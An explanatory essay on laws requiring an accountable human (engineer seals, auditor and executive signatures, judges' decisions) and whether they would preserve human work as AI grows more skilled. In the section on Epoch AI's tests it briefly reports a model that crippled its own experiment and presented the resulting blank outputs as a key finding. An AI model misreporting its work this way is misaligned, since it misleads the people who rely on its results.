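# Legal requirements for an accountable human in consequential decisions, and whether they would keep human work essential after AI surpasses human skill

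## What an accountable-human requirement is

Many laws allow a consequential act only when a particular kind of person has taken responsibility for it. For example, an engineer seals a design, an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, a judge gives judgment, and two pilots sit in the cockpit. In professions such as engineering, legislators wrote these rules to keep unqualified people away from dangerous work. As AI systems do more of the work, the rules also keep a human in processes that might otherwise run without one. Whether they would keep human work essential once AI is more skilled depends on what each rule requires, and the requirements vary widely.

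If an AI system produced a complete and faultless design for a road bridge in Texas, the county still could not build it until a licensed engineer had put her name to it. Under the Texas Legislature's engineering statute, the state and its subdivisions may not construct a public work that bears on public health, welfare or safety unless an engineer has prepared the plans. Officials who enforce the engineering laws may accept a plan only if it carries an engineer's seal, including the engineer's name, as evidence that an engineer prepared it. California also requires interim civil engineering documents to carry a note of their purpose, such as "preliminary" or "not for construction", according to the text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

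The rule's reach varies. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2229* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) restates a stricter version, which reserves structural engineering on "significant structures", including long bridges, to people with a separate structural licence. That licence requires at least two years of structural experience on top of the eight years required for an ordinary licence. The bill took effect on June 11, 2026, according to *Washington Engineering Law Update (HB 2229)* (Jean-Newman, 2026). In Texas, by contrast, some modest private buildings need no engineer. The flowchart in *When is a Professional Engineer required on a project?* (Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors) uses criteria such as the number of storeys, a floor area of 5,000 square feet and a span of 24 feet.

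An accountable-human requirement is a legal rule, like the one on the Texas bridge, that makes an act valid or lawful only if an identified natural person (a human, not a company) signs for it, decides it or is present for it. This is narrower than "human in the loop", which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply to any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They note that more than forty US government policies call for some human oversight or involvement. Involvement is a weaker demand, because a policy can call for someone to look at a result without making the result void if nobody does.

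Plenty of human work survives automation for reasons unrelated to such a rule. Sometimes customers prefer a person. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, give the example of high-value insurance sales, where fewer prospects buy when AI leads the conversation. They distinguish this from audit sign-off, which a statute requires a person to do, and from firms that automated customer service, disliked the quality and brought people back. Those firms can reverse their decision and customers' tastes can change without any change in the law, but a company legally required to have a person sign its audit can't choose to drop that person. The reasons can overlap, as Ravindran and colleagues allow. A client who is obliged to have a human auditor may also want one, in which case repealing the rule would not remove the person.

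A general duty of care is easier to mistake for an accountable-human requirement because it is also law. A manufacturer that must take reasonable care over its products will often have someone inspect them. But the duty doesn't specify who must do this, and if a machine inspects better, using the machine may be the more careful choice. Crootof and colleagues accordingly list liability rules both among the laws that encourage keeping a human in the loop and among those that discourage it. The Texas official, by contrast, must refuse the unsealed plan however good it is.

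### Licence, liability and accountability

A licence is revocable permission from the state to do work that it forbids to everyone else. A Texas engineer's licence normally requires an approved degree, examinations, at least four years of practice (eight if the degree is not on the approved list) and good character. Applicants also submit fingerprints. The licensing board can suspend or revoke the licence for gross negligence, incompetency or misconduct, among other grounds.

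Liability is the duty to pay, or to bear some other legal penalty, when things go wrong. The liable party doesn't have to be licensed or human. Companies are routinely liable, and insurers take on the cost for a premium. The Texas board has little to do with liability, since it can order an engineer to refund a client's fee under a settlement but may not order any other damages.

The accountable person is the identified person who must explain the act to a board or a court, and who personally loses something if the explanation is not good enough. An engineer can be accountable for a collapse even though her employer's insurer pays for the damage.

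The engineering firm SGH points out that AI is not a person, and so cannot make the legally recognised assertion behind an engineer's stamp that the signer prepared the work or directly supervised it. NCSEA's *Professional Practice*, guidance from a structural engineers' association, says the engineer must validate output whether it comes from AI, an intern or a software tool. On either view, the engineer remains answerable for the work even if better AI takes over doing it. It is less settled how much she must do before she can honestly answer for it. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's product. The answer depends on responsible charge, the degree of personal control over the work that the law requires of an engineer before she seals it.

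A company cannot take the engineer's place either. A Texas firm may register to offer engineering, but only engineers may practice it.

### Signing, deciding and being present

The engineer's seal is an example of a signing rule, which requires a qualified person to certify work that others, or machines, may have done. The rule leaves open how much time that person spends. Applying a seal takes seconds, while checking a bridge properly may take weeks, but the drawing gets the same seal either way. The key measure is human time per decision, meaning the hours of qualified human work that the rule, as enforced, requires for each unit of output. A board that punishes careless sealing makes the rule require more hours than a board that never reviews sealed work.

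A deciding rule requires a person to make the decision, not merely approve its form. Courts are the standard case. A judge may start from a draft that a clerk or a program wrote, but the conclusion has to be her own. At least in principle, this sets a minimum time for each case, because she must learn enough about it to be able to decide it the other way. If nobody checks anything except the signature, however, a deciding rule becomes a signing rule in practice.

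A presence rule requires one or more people to be on duty while an activity goes on. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe’s problems?*, an essay on AI and European growth, notes that European rules require human pilots on the flight deck throughout a flight, even though autopilots can handle most of it. The time required grows with the length of the activity, so two pilots on a ten-hour flight are on duty for a total of twenty hours, whether or not they touch the controls. The essay also cites EU rules that require people to monitor trading programs and be able to shut them down. One person might cover many thousands of trades this way, so a presence rule requires a lot of human time only where each unit of output needs its own crew.

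Some rules fit more than one of these kinds. A notary who authenticates a signature signs a certificate, which looks like a signing rule, but the certificate typically attests that the signer appeared before the notary and proved who they were, so the notary must also be present. An AI system could draft the contract in a second without shortening the notary's few minutes. The Texas bridge is also a mixed case, because the section that requires an engineer's plans also requires the engineering construction to proceed under an engineer's direct supervision. This second duty works like a presence rule, though how strict it is depends on how the board reads "direct supervision", and a faster design does not shorten it. The scheme works if it is applied to duties rather than jobs, since an engineer or a ship's master may owe several duties at once, and the one that takes the most time sets the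 limit.

### How a small task can come to limit a large one

Baumol cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, bears directly on these rules. The relative cost of an activity rises when its productivity grows slowly while productivity elsewhere grows fast. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer workers for each thing they make. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Silicon Continent gives the example of hairdressers, who earn far more than in 1950 without cutting hair much faster.

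A hypothetical design office has ten licensed engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 20,000 hours in total. Each bridge design takes 380 hours of calculation and drawing and a 20-hour check before an engineer seals it, so the office produces 50 designs a year. If AI took over the calculation and drawing at trivial cost, the engineers would need to do only the checks, and output would rise to 1,000 designs a year. Making the AI a hundred times faster would not raise output further, because the checks, which used to take 5% of the engineers' time, would already take all of it. The check would become a bottleneck task, meaning one that must expand or become ever more valuable for total output to keep growing.

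Cost follows. Say an engineer's hour costs $100, so that a check costs $2,000. If AI has made other work so productive that these engineers could earn five times as much elsewhere, the office must match the offer, and the same check costs $10,000. (Baumol's mechanism does assume that there is better-paid human work to leave for. If AI has taken that work as well, any rise in the engineers' pay would have to come from the scarcity that the rule itself creates.)

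Silicon Continent describes European human-in-the-loop laws as intentional bottlenecks, under which a process moves only as fast as the slowest human involved. That is true of the office with the 20-hour check. But if the check took one hour, the same ten engineers could seal 20,000 designs a year under the same statute. The law would still require a human for every bridge, but it would no longer require much human time, which is what runs short as output grows.

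### What it means for AI to exceed human skill

For assessing these rules, AI exceeds human skill at a task when, working alone from the same materials, it does the task more reliably than the qualified people the law would otherwise put in charge, judged by their profession's standard. This definition applies to one task at a time and leaves open whether a less skilled reviewer could still catch some of the AI's mistakes.

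By late 2026 AI had reached this level in some areas. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player explores and solves unfamiliar environments, it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels.

AI models still fall short on some ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests them on tasks from its own employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models each got 11 tasks, roughly the context that a new hire would have, one attempt and no human help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee.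 One model set the text allowance in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about the systems under test. In a November round that included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's general index of capabilities.

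The range of tasks AI can do is still growing. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the October test because one model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. None of the tested tasks involved designing a bridge, but the pass mark is similar to the standard for structural drawings, which builders can't use if they are only 65% right. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, describes discussions among structural engineers that centre on automating tasks such as load calculations and connection design, and objects to their assumptions about professional judgment.

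### Four conditions for a lasting bottleneck

If AI surpassed licensed engineers at designing bridges, four conditions would all have to hold for the seal to preserve a human bottleneck.

The requirement could keep human work essential only while it remained law. A legislature that came to trust AI designs could repeal it, or license a company instead of a person to take legal responsibility for the design.

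The rule would also have to require human time for each unit of output, as the 20-hour check does and a one-minute glance hardly does. This condition is the hardest to judge from a statute's wording, because it depends on what boards and courts will accept as a proper check.

People must also be unable to evade the rule by keeping projects under the thresholds or moving the work to a place without such a rule. Bridges are a favourable case because a bridge has to stand where the traffic is, under the law of that place. Work that people can deliver as a file from anywhere is easier to move.

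Finally, the output must be essential to growth. Sealed designs could run short while the rest of the economy expanded by producing goods that need no seal. Bridges would then become expensive and licensed engineers might be very well paid, but total output could keep rising without many more bridges or engineers.

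## Signing and certifying: engineers and auditors

An engineer's licensing board decides what counts as responsible charge of a design, which determines how long she must spend on it before sealing it. Wyoming passed the first state licensing law for engineers in 1907, after its state engineer found lawyers, notaries and other untrained people drawing the maps for water rights applications. Disasters then led other states to act. California began to license civil engineers in 1929, a year after the St. Francis Dam failed and killed more than 400 people. Texas followed in 1937, within months of a gas explosion that killed about 300 pupils and staff at a school in New London. By about 1950 every state had a licensing law for engineers.

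### What a seal asserts

Each state writes its own law, but many borrow from models drafted by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards. NCEES's Model Law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering work. The definition doesn't specify a number of hours or list any steps.

Alabama's definition is fuller. Its Administrative Code also makes the engineer in responsible charge legally responsible for the work, and says she "shall have made decisions on technical matters of policy and design". She must have used her own judgment in all the engineering matters in the design. Read literally, this is nearly a deciding rule. An engineer who reviews a finished AI design and finds no fault may not have made its decisions. She could reply that she made each choice by considering and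 adopting it, which is how senior engineers have long treated their juniors' drawings. The wording allows both readings, but under either one she may not seal choices she never considered.

CSI (2024), an institute for people who write construction specifications, points out that state laws typically require a seal only on certain documents, but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of everything that counts as practising the profession, at every stage of a project. So a firm could not lawfully let an AI system run the early design work unsupervised and bring in an engineer only for the final drawings.

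An engineer's seal is easy to make. Alabama, for example, accepts rubber stamps and computer-generated seals, according to a survey of state sealing rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. The seal matters because of what the engineer asserts by applying it. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) include a proposal to write that assertion into the Model Law's definition of a seal, so that an engineer who applies one represents that she is "in responsible control of the sealed document".

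A Missouri case shows how much responsibility an engineer accepts by sealing drawings. In July 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced long hanger rods with pairs of shorter ones, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and the structural engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings. The state board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988, ruling that an engineer cannot delegate the responsibility that comes with the seal. An engineer who left the connections to an AI system and didn't check them would probably have no stronger defence.

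### Plan stamping and forged seals

Plan stamping means sealing work that somebody else did outside the engineer's control, usually for a fee. The training provider PDHonline lists it among the most common violations in boards' newsletters, and describes the violation as sealing work the engineer had not supervised without preparing her own evaluation and written report. That suggests an engineer who comes late to a design may lawfully seal it after reviewing it thoroughly. North Carolina's wording is stricter. *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (2024), from the state's engineering board, NCBELS, explains that an engineer may not seal a document unless she was in responsible charge of the work "through direct control and personal supervision".

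Boards punish plan stamping with reprimands, fines, compulsory courses and suspension, and in serious cases they revoke the licence. North Carolina's board can also restrict the kinds of work an engineer may do or make her retake an exam, according to *Ethics Program* (2026), a slide deck from the state's transport department (NCDOT). These penalties give engineers a reason to check the plans they stamp. But boards act mostly on complaints, so they may never notice a plan stamper whose structures stand up, and better AI would make that more likely.

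A forged seal leaves no accountable person behind the plans. Boards have received more complaints about contractors on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr who put a real engineer's name and seal on plans the engineer has never seen, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). The engineer often finds out only when a disappointed client or a reviewing official calls. Many of the contractors work from abroad, and most boards have no authority to take the websites to court.

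NCEES's law enforcement committee thought the model sealing rule needed an update, but recommended waiting until somebody settles on better security measures. Lance Kinney, who runs the Texas board and chairs the licensure committee, presented that committee with the more radical option of replacing the seal with the sort of digital authentication banks use, such as two-factor checks or cryptographic keys. This would prove that a particular engineer had approved a particular file, but not that she had read it.

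### What boards require when engineers use AI

North Carolina's board, NCBELS, approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on July 16, 2025. Under these guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must stay in responsible charge of all the work, exercise direct control and oversee all the data that goes in. She must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

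The guidance also says the engineer should review the work in progress as well as the final product, have authority to change or reject either, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The AI may receive only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and the engineer must keep records of inputs, outputs, calculations and validation procedures. She should not use AI to take on projects in a field where she lacks established competence, which rules out having one engineer with a good enough system seal everything from foundations to wiring.

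The reproduction test matters most when AI is better than the engineer. "Capable of" seems to require only the ability to reproduce a design, so she would not have to redo every one. "Independently from any AI program" seems to leave her free to use conventional analysis software. But if an AI system designed a lighter and safer bridge by a method no engineer could follow, then on a strict reading nobody in North Carolina could seal it, because nobody could arrive at the same design without AI. Bridges would be limited to what people can design themselves. A more generous reading would require only that the engineer can reproduce, from the finished geometry, the calculations showing that the bridge will stand. Checking a design is usually easier than finding it, so engineers could still pass this version of the test even if AI were far more skilled. Elsewhere, the guidelines call for the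 engineer to be able to understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce the results, which doesn't settle which reading is right.

The document is guidance on existing law, and much of it is worded as what engineers "should" do. The board would have to rely on the underlying rule to discipline someone, and it had recently loosened that rule in one respect. Before May 2024 an engineer could be in responsible charge only of an employee's work, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Law*, an article on the amendment. The old text also described supervision in terms of running a firm, including client contacts, financial control and staff training. The test is now whether the engineer has full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. NCBELS does not present this as a change for AI, but a test of knowledge and control is easier to apply to software than a test about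 employees.

Other bodies have been less specific. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgment and that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for design and public safety. In August 2025 the state boards adopted a position statement on responsible use of AI, which NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) describes as a way to address ethical concerns. In *Artificial intelligence and the engineer*, Ramsey (2025), the chair of Florida's board, expects AI to take over repetitive calculations, documentation and compliance checks, but not to replace engineering expertise "in the near term at least". That forecast is about skill, and it gives no guidance on how to apply the rule if it proves wrong.

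Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. She recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling, summaries and other office work before using it on sealed designs. The framework is her own, not NCEES policy. Investigators applying it would still need to know whether, for example, ten minutes of oversight was "appropriate".

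By the summer of 2026, NCEES had not turned any of this into model law. None of the 96 motions on the agenda for its August meeting has AI as its stated topic. The proposed definition of a seal came from the concern about forgery, and a vote in favour would only instruct another committee to draft the change, which states could then adopt or ignore. One proposal, from NCEES's structural task force, would widen the human requirement by changing the definition of engineering practice to explicitly include assessing the condition of existing structures. The task force concluded from recent failures that this work needs advanced judgment. It rated the judgment involved as high, compared with medium for routine inspection and low for overseeing construction.

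### The industrial exemption

Much American engineering falls outside these rules. Most states have an industrial exemption, which lets a company's own employees do engineering on its products or facilities without a licence. In Texas, it covers work on products the company manufactures and reasonable changes to its own buildings where the public has no access. Engineers who design cars, washing machines or computer chips therefore usually need no seal, though federal safety rules and product liability may still apply to what they make.

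A common estimate is that about a fifth of US engineers hold a licence, though the figure depends on who counts as an engineer. The proportion is much higher in civil and structural work than in electronics, and licensed engineers are concentrated in buildings, roads, water systems and other work that the public relies on directly. This seriously limits the seal's ability to keep human engineers essential, because a manufacturer could replace an unlicensed design team with AI today without a licensing board's approval.

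Legislators sometimes narrow the exemption after a disaster. In September 2018 high-pressure gas surged into homes in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. The utility had been replacing pipes under plans that no licensed engineer had sealed, which state law then allowed. Federal accident investigators urged Massachusetts to end the exemption for such work, and the state did so that year. A bad failure in an AI-designed product could lead legislators to narrow the exemption in another industry.

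### What auditors sign

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. In the US, the usual opinion is that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the applicable accounting rules. In the UK and the EU, the equivalent phrase is a "true and fair view". For larger listed companies in the US, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate.

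The auditor's opinion offers reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. It does not certify that the business is sound or that every entry is right, so auditors have always been able to test samples and concentrate on risky areas. A company with ten times as many transactions does not need an audit ten times as long, so human time per transaction was falling long before anyone used AI.

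The US, the EU and the UK differ over who must sign an audit report. In the US, the audit firm signs in its own name. Since 2017 it has also had to name the engagement partner, the individual who leads the audit, in a public filing with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under EU law, at least the individual auditor who carried out the audit on the firm's behalf must sign. In the UK, the "senior statutory auditor" signs in her own name for the firm, and can commit a crime if she knowingly or recklessly lets the report include something materially misleading.

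Requiring only a firm's signature would not make a human accountable, because a firm is not a natural person. US auditing standards add that accountability by making the engagement partner responsible for the audit and requiring a second qualified reviewer to approve the report before the firm issues it. The PCAOB can also bar individuals from audit work. Even so, of the three arrangements, the American one is the closest to licensing a company in place of a person.

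A signature rule may protect little of the work around the signature. Ravindran and colleagues write that AI tools in India increasingly read invoices, reconcile bank statements and pre-fill tax returns for chartered accountants, leaving them largely to validate and sign off the filings. They add that nobody has published independent, audited figures on how much time this saves.

### The work behind the audit signature

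Auditing standards cover process in more detail than the engineering definitions do. The auditor must gather sufficient appropriate evidence to support the opinion. Under PCAOB standards, the audit file must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An inspector can therefore use the file to reconstruct the audit, but a building official cannot tell from a sealed drawing how the engineer checked the work.

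The international standard on managing audit quality, which the UK has adopted with additions, also requires the partner to be "sufficiently and appropriately involved throughout the audit engagement", enough to judge whether the team's significant judgments and conclusions are right. EU law goes a little further, requiring the lead partner to be actively involved and the auditor to "devote sufficient time to the engagement". Legal texts rarely mention human time directly, and this one doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

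These duties bind the partner far more than they bind her staff. Suppose an audit takes 5,000 hours, of which the partner works 250. At 2,000 hours a year, she can lead eight such audits. If AI took over all 4,750 hours of her team's work, she could still lead only eight, unless the firm also reduced the hours she spends on each. The rule would preserve the partner's work but wouldn't protect the jobs of junior staff, who are the usual source of future partners.

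Audit regulators have so far fitted AI into these duties without relaxing them, and neither the UK guidance nor the US rules discussed here allow software to take the partner's place. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit that gives an example of a tool and explains how firms should document such tools. A review it released at the same time found that the six largest firms generally did not measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. In the US, PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so auditors of calendar-year companies first apply them to the 2026 accounts. When a program scans a whole ledger and flags unusual items, the auditor has to work out whether they point to a misstatement or a weakness in controls. Software that tests every transaction can therefore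 create more human work, at least until AI can also investigate the flagged items.

### What executives certify

Senior executives, as well as the auditor, sign for a listed company's accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report personally. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

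A separate criminal provision backs this up with heavier penalties than most accountable-human requirements carry. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if she does so wilfully.

Yet the rule requires very little human time relative to a company's output. Two officers sign four reports a year, whether the company handles a thousand transactions or a billion. Many companies also ask lower-level managers to sign internal certifications that the executives can rely on, but the Act doesn't require this. An executive could rely instead on an AI system that monitored the controls, so the rule would keep two people answerable without slowing the company down. Because an executive's statement about accuracy depends on what she knows, an error by a system she had good reason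 to trust would probably not make her criminally liable.

### From 50 designs a year to 120,000

An engineer's seal applies to each design, so the hours spent on each one matter more. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year can seal 50 designs if she spends 40 hours on each, 2,000 at one hour each, and 120,000 at one minute each. AI could cut her time on each design by taking over most of the checking as well as the design work. Increasing the number of sealed designs by hiring more engineers is harder, because a licence takes years of experience. NCEES's *Policy manual* (2025) recommends as many as 20 years for applicants with no degree, in the states that admit them.

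The Model Law's phrase "direct control and personal supervision" sets no minimum for the time an engineer must spend. A board would surely find that an engineer who spent one minute on a bridge design had not supervised it. That finding would be much harder to reach if the engineer had spent an hour and used it well, and the AI had already documented every calculation.

Alabama's wording does better because it requires the engineer to have exercised judgment on all the engineering matters in the design. Suppose a modest bridge involves 60 real decisions, such as the type of foundation or the spacing of the girders, and she spends two minutes on each. Each design then takes her two hours, so she can complete 1,000 a year. At one minute per design, she would have one second for each decision. Her yearly limit therefore depends on how many decisions each design contains, which a firm can reduce.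 If it builds the same small bridge at 200 sites, most of the decisions are already made, and only the ground conditions and a few dimensions need fresh judgment.

North Carolina's guidelines also require other work that takes an engineer's time. A licensed professional has to verify the input data, including surveys, soil reports and loads, and a faster AI does not shorten this work. If verification takes three hours and review takes two, one engineer doing both can handle at most 400 designs a year. The duty to direct the work throughout its development is weaker than it looks, because an AI system may develop the design in a few minutes. The engineer would have to make the system pause to review work in progress.

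The duty to answer questions would be the easiest for a board to test. An engineer who signs 50 designs a year should be able to explain from memory why she accepted a particular foundation. If she signed 2,000, she would need her notes, and an AI system could write excellent ones. NCBELS asks for personal awareness of a project's needs and limitations. That should mean more than reading out an explanation prepared by the software, but the distinction would be hard to enforce.

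So the wording limits an engineer to well below 120,000 designs a year but allows more than 50. Where the limit falls between those figures depends on enforcement. A board could reject 120,000 from the count alone, since 480 designs in an eight-hour day leave no time to open the files. At 2,000 a year, or eight a day, it would have to call the engineer in, pick a design and ask her to defend it.

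## Deciding in person: judges and officials

A licensing board can ask an engineer to defend a design that other people drew. A judge's duty goes further, because she must reach the judgment herself no matter who drafted it. Yet few constitutions explicitly require judges to be human. The requirement mostly follows from rules written when only humans could do the job.

### Where the human judge comes from

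Article III of the US Constitution gives the judicial power to courts whose judges "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour", for pay that Congress may not reduce. It sets no minimum age and requires no law degree. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges" and guarantees everyone their lawful judge, meaning the judge whom general rules assign to the case in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". All three texts presuppose that the judge is a person. Article III's salary protection, for example, would have little purpose if the judge were a program.

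The rules on appointment are more definite. A US president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, and German law limits judicial office to German citizens. A program's judgment would be void however skilled the program was, because the program, like the court's caretaker, would not hold the office.

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) is a leading American case on how much help a decision-maker may take. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge, and the agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though assistants could sift and analyse the evidence for him. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court ruled that nobody should have questioned the secretary about how he had studied the record. So an official must consider the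 evidence, but it is very hard to find out whether he did.

The duty to give reasons partly fills this gap. Italy's constitution requires reasons for every judicial decision, and procedural codes in many other countries have similar rules. Reasons show the losing side what to appeal against. They also used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about the case, but that evidence is weaker now that a language model can write them in seconds.

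Courts sometimes find a requirement for a human in the word "decision". In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to let a man settle his debt without further interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a "decision" because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to drop the interest, so the tax office could still claim it.

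Legislatures have already dropped the assumption that a person decides for some officials' decisions. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions where another law permits it and the authority has no discretion. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the minister's own. Both countries made these changes by ordinary statute. Automating judges' decisions would be harder wherever the constitution gives judges the power to decide.

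### What courts tell their judges about AI

As AI reached the courts, several judiciaries put in writing the old assumption that judges decide cases themselves. China's rule has the firmest wording. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding in a judge's place in any case, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only as a supplementary reference and can refuse to use the tools. Whoever makes the decision stays responsible for it.

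The document is a statement of judicial policy, so the court could replace it without asking the legislature. So far the court has kept to it. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). In September the court extended the principle to the parties, who must now verify the laws and cases in any filing they prepare with AI, disclose that they used it and answer for the result (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*).

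The rule has not stopped human time per decision from falling. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up by 249 from the year before, with the help of an AI system that covers 85 procedures from filing to document preparation. The figures in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) come from the city's court, which built the system, and the system was about to be introduced in dozens more cities. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the average time per case fell from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. The court's figures don't show whether the judgments got better or worse, or how much of the saving came from clerical work that no judge needed to do. But article 5 was in force in both years, and its wording would not stop the average from falling to one hour.

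Article 10 of the Chinese opinions may weaken the judge's independence from the machine, because it encourages courts to develop AI that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual criteria. A judge who disagrees with the system may have to explain herself to a superior. She still makes the decision, but it is easiest to agree with the system because that attracts no attention.

Colombia's rule came out of a lawsuit in which a mother sued a health insurer over the fees it charged for her autistic son's treatment. The appeal judge consulted ChatGPT while writing the ruling. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional examined whether this had violated the right to due process. According to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* (2024), one issue was whether a human judge or an AI system had made the decision. The court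 found no violation, because the judge had already reached and justified a decision before using ChatGPT. However, it faulted him for not being fully transparent about his use of the tool.

The court then set out principles for every Colombian judge, including human control, verification and the "non-substitution of human rationality", according to the law firm CMS. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to circulate the ruling to all courts, and the council adopted detailed guidelines that December. The principles are demanding, but the test that decided the case depends on when the judge read the AI's answer, which only the judge knows. A judge who read it first and was persuaded could write the same ruling as one who read it last.

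England and Wales rely on guidance, which the judiciary revised twice in 2025, six months apart. The latest version is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name and must always read the underlying documents themselves. This duty to read comes closer to requiring a minimum amount of human time than anything in the Chinese or Colombian rules, because a judge can't read 300 pages of evidence in ten minutes, even if an AI has summarised them perfectly.

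Since July 31, 2025, US federal courts have had interim guidance that cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends that users independently verify everything an AI produces, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). Because the guidance only cautions and recommends, it leaves judges a lot of freedom. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% did so weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter had no policy.

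Shortly before the guidance came out, two federal judges issued orders containing invented material, including made-up quotations that one order attributed to the defendants. In October 2025 the judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft the orders. In February 2026 a federal appeals court remarked in a Texas election case that the public must not come to think that judges outsource their decisions. The court was responding to a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI on a case, possibly the same one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

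### Judges and language models on the same cases

Two experiments suggest that judges are no better than AI at applying the law, which makes all of these rules harder to defend. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated a study that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016. The original study gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Each judge received one of four versions of the file, which differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent.

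Only the precedent should have mattered, but it had no detectable effect on the judges. They upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that the precedent strongly affected its decisions, while how sympathetic the defendant was did not. Law students who took part in the judges' experiment had also followed the precedent. Attempts to prompt the model to decide more like a judge had little success.

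The second experiment, from 2026, used a routine car accident case in which the court first had to decide which of two states' laws applied. Some of the 61 federal judges in the original study had to apply a firm rule, and others a flexible standard that weighs each state's connection to the case. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described the judges' results in a lecture that April as inconsistent, with occasional factual and legal errors.

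The results are lopsided, and the models have improved since. But the scoring method counts every departure from the law as a mistake, which is fair only where the law is a firm rule. Flexible standards exist so that judges can weigh the circumstances, and a judge who weighs them differently from the researchers has not necessarily got the law wrong.

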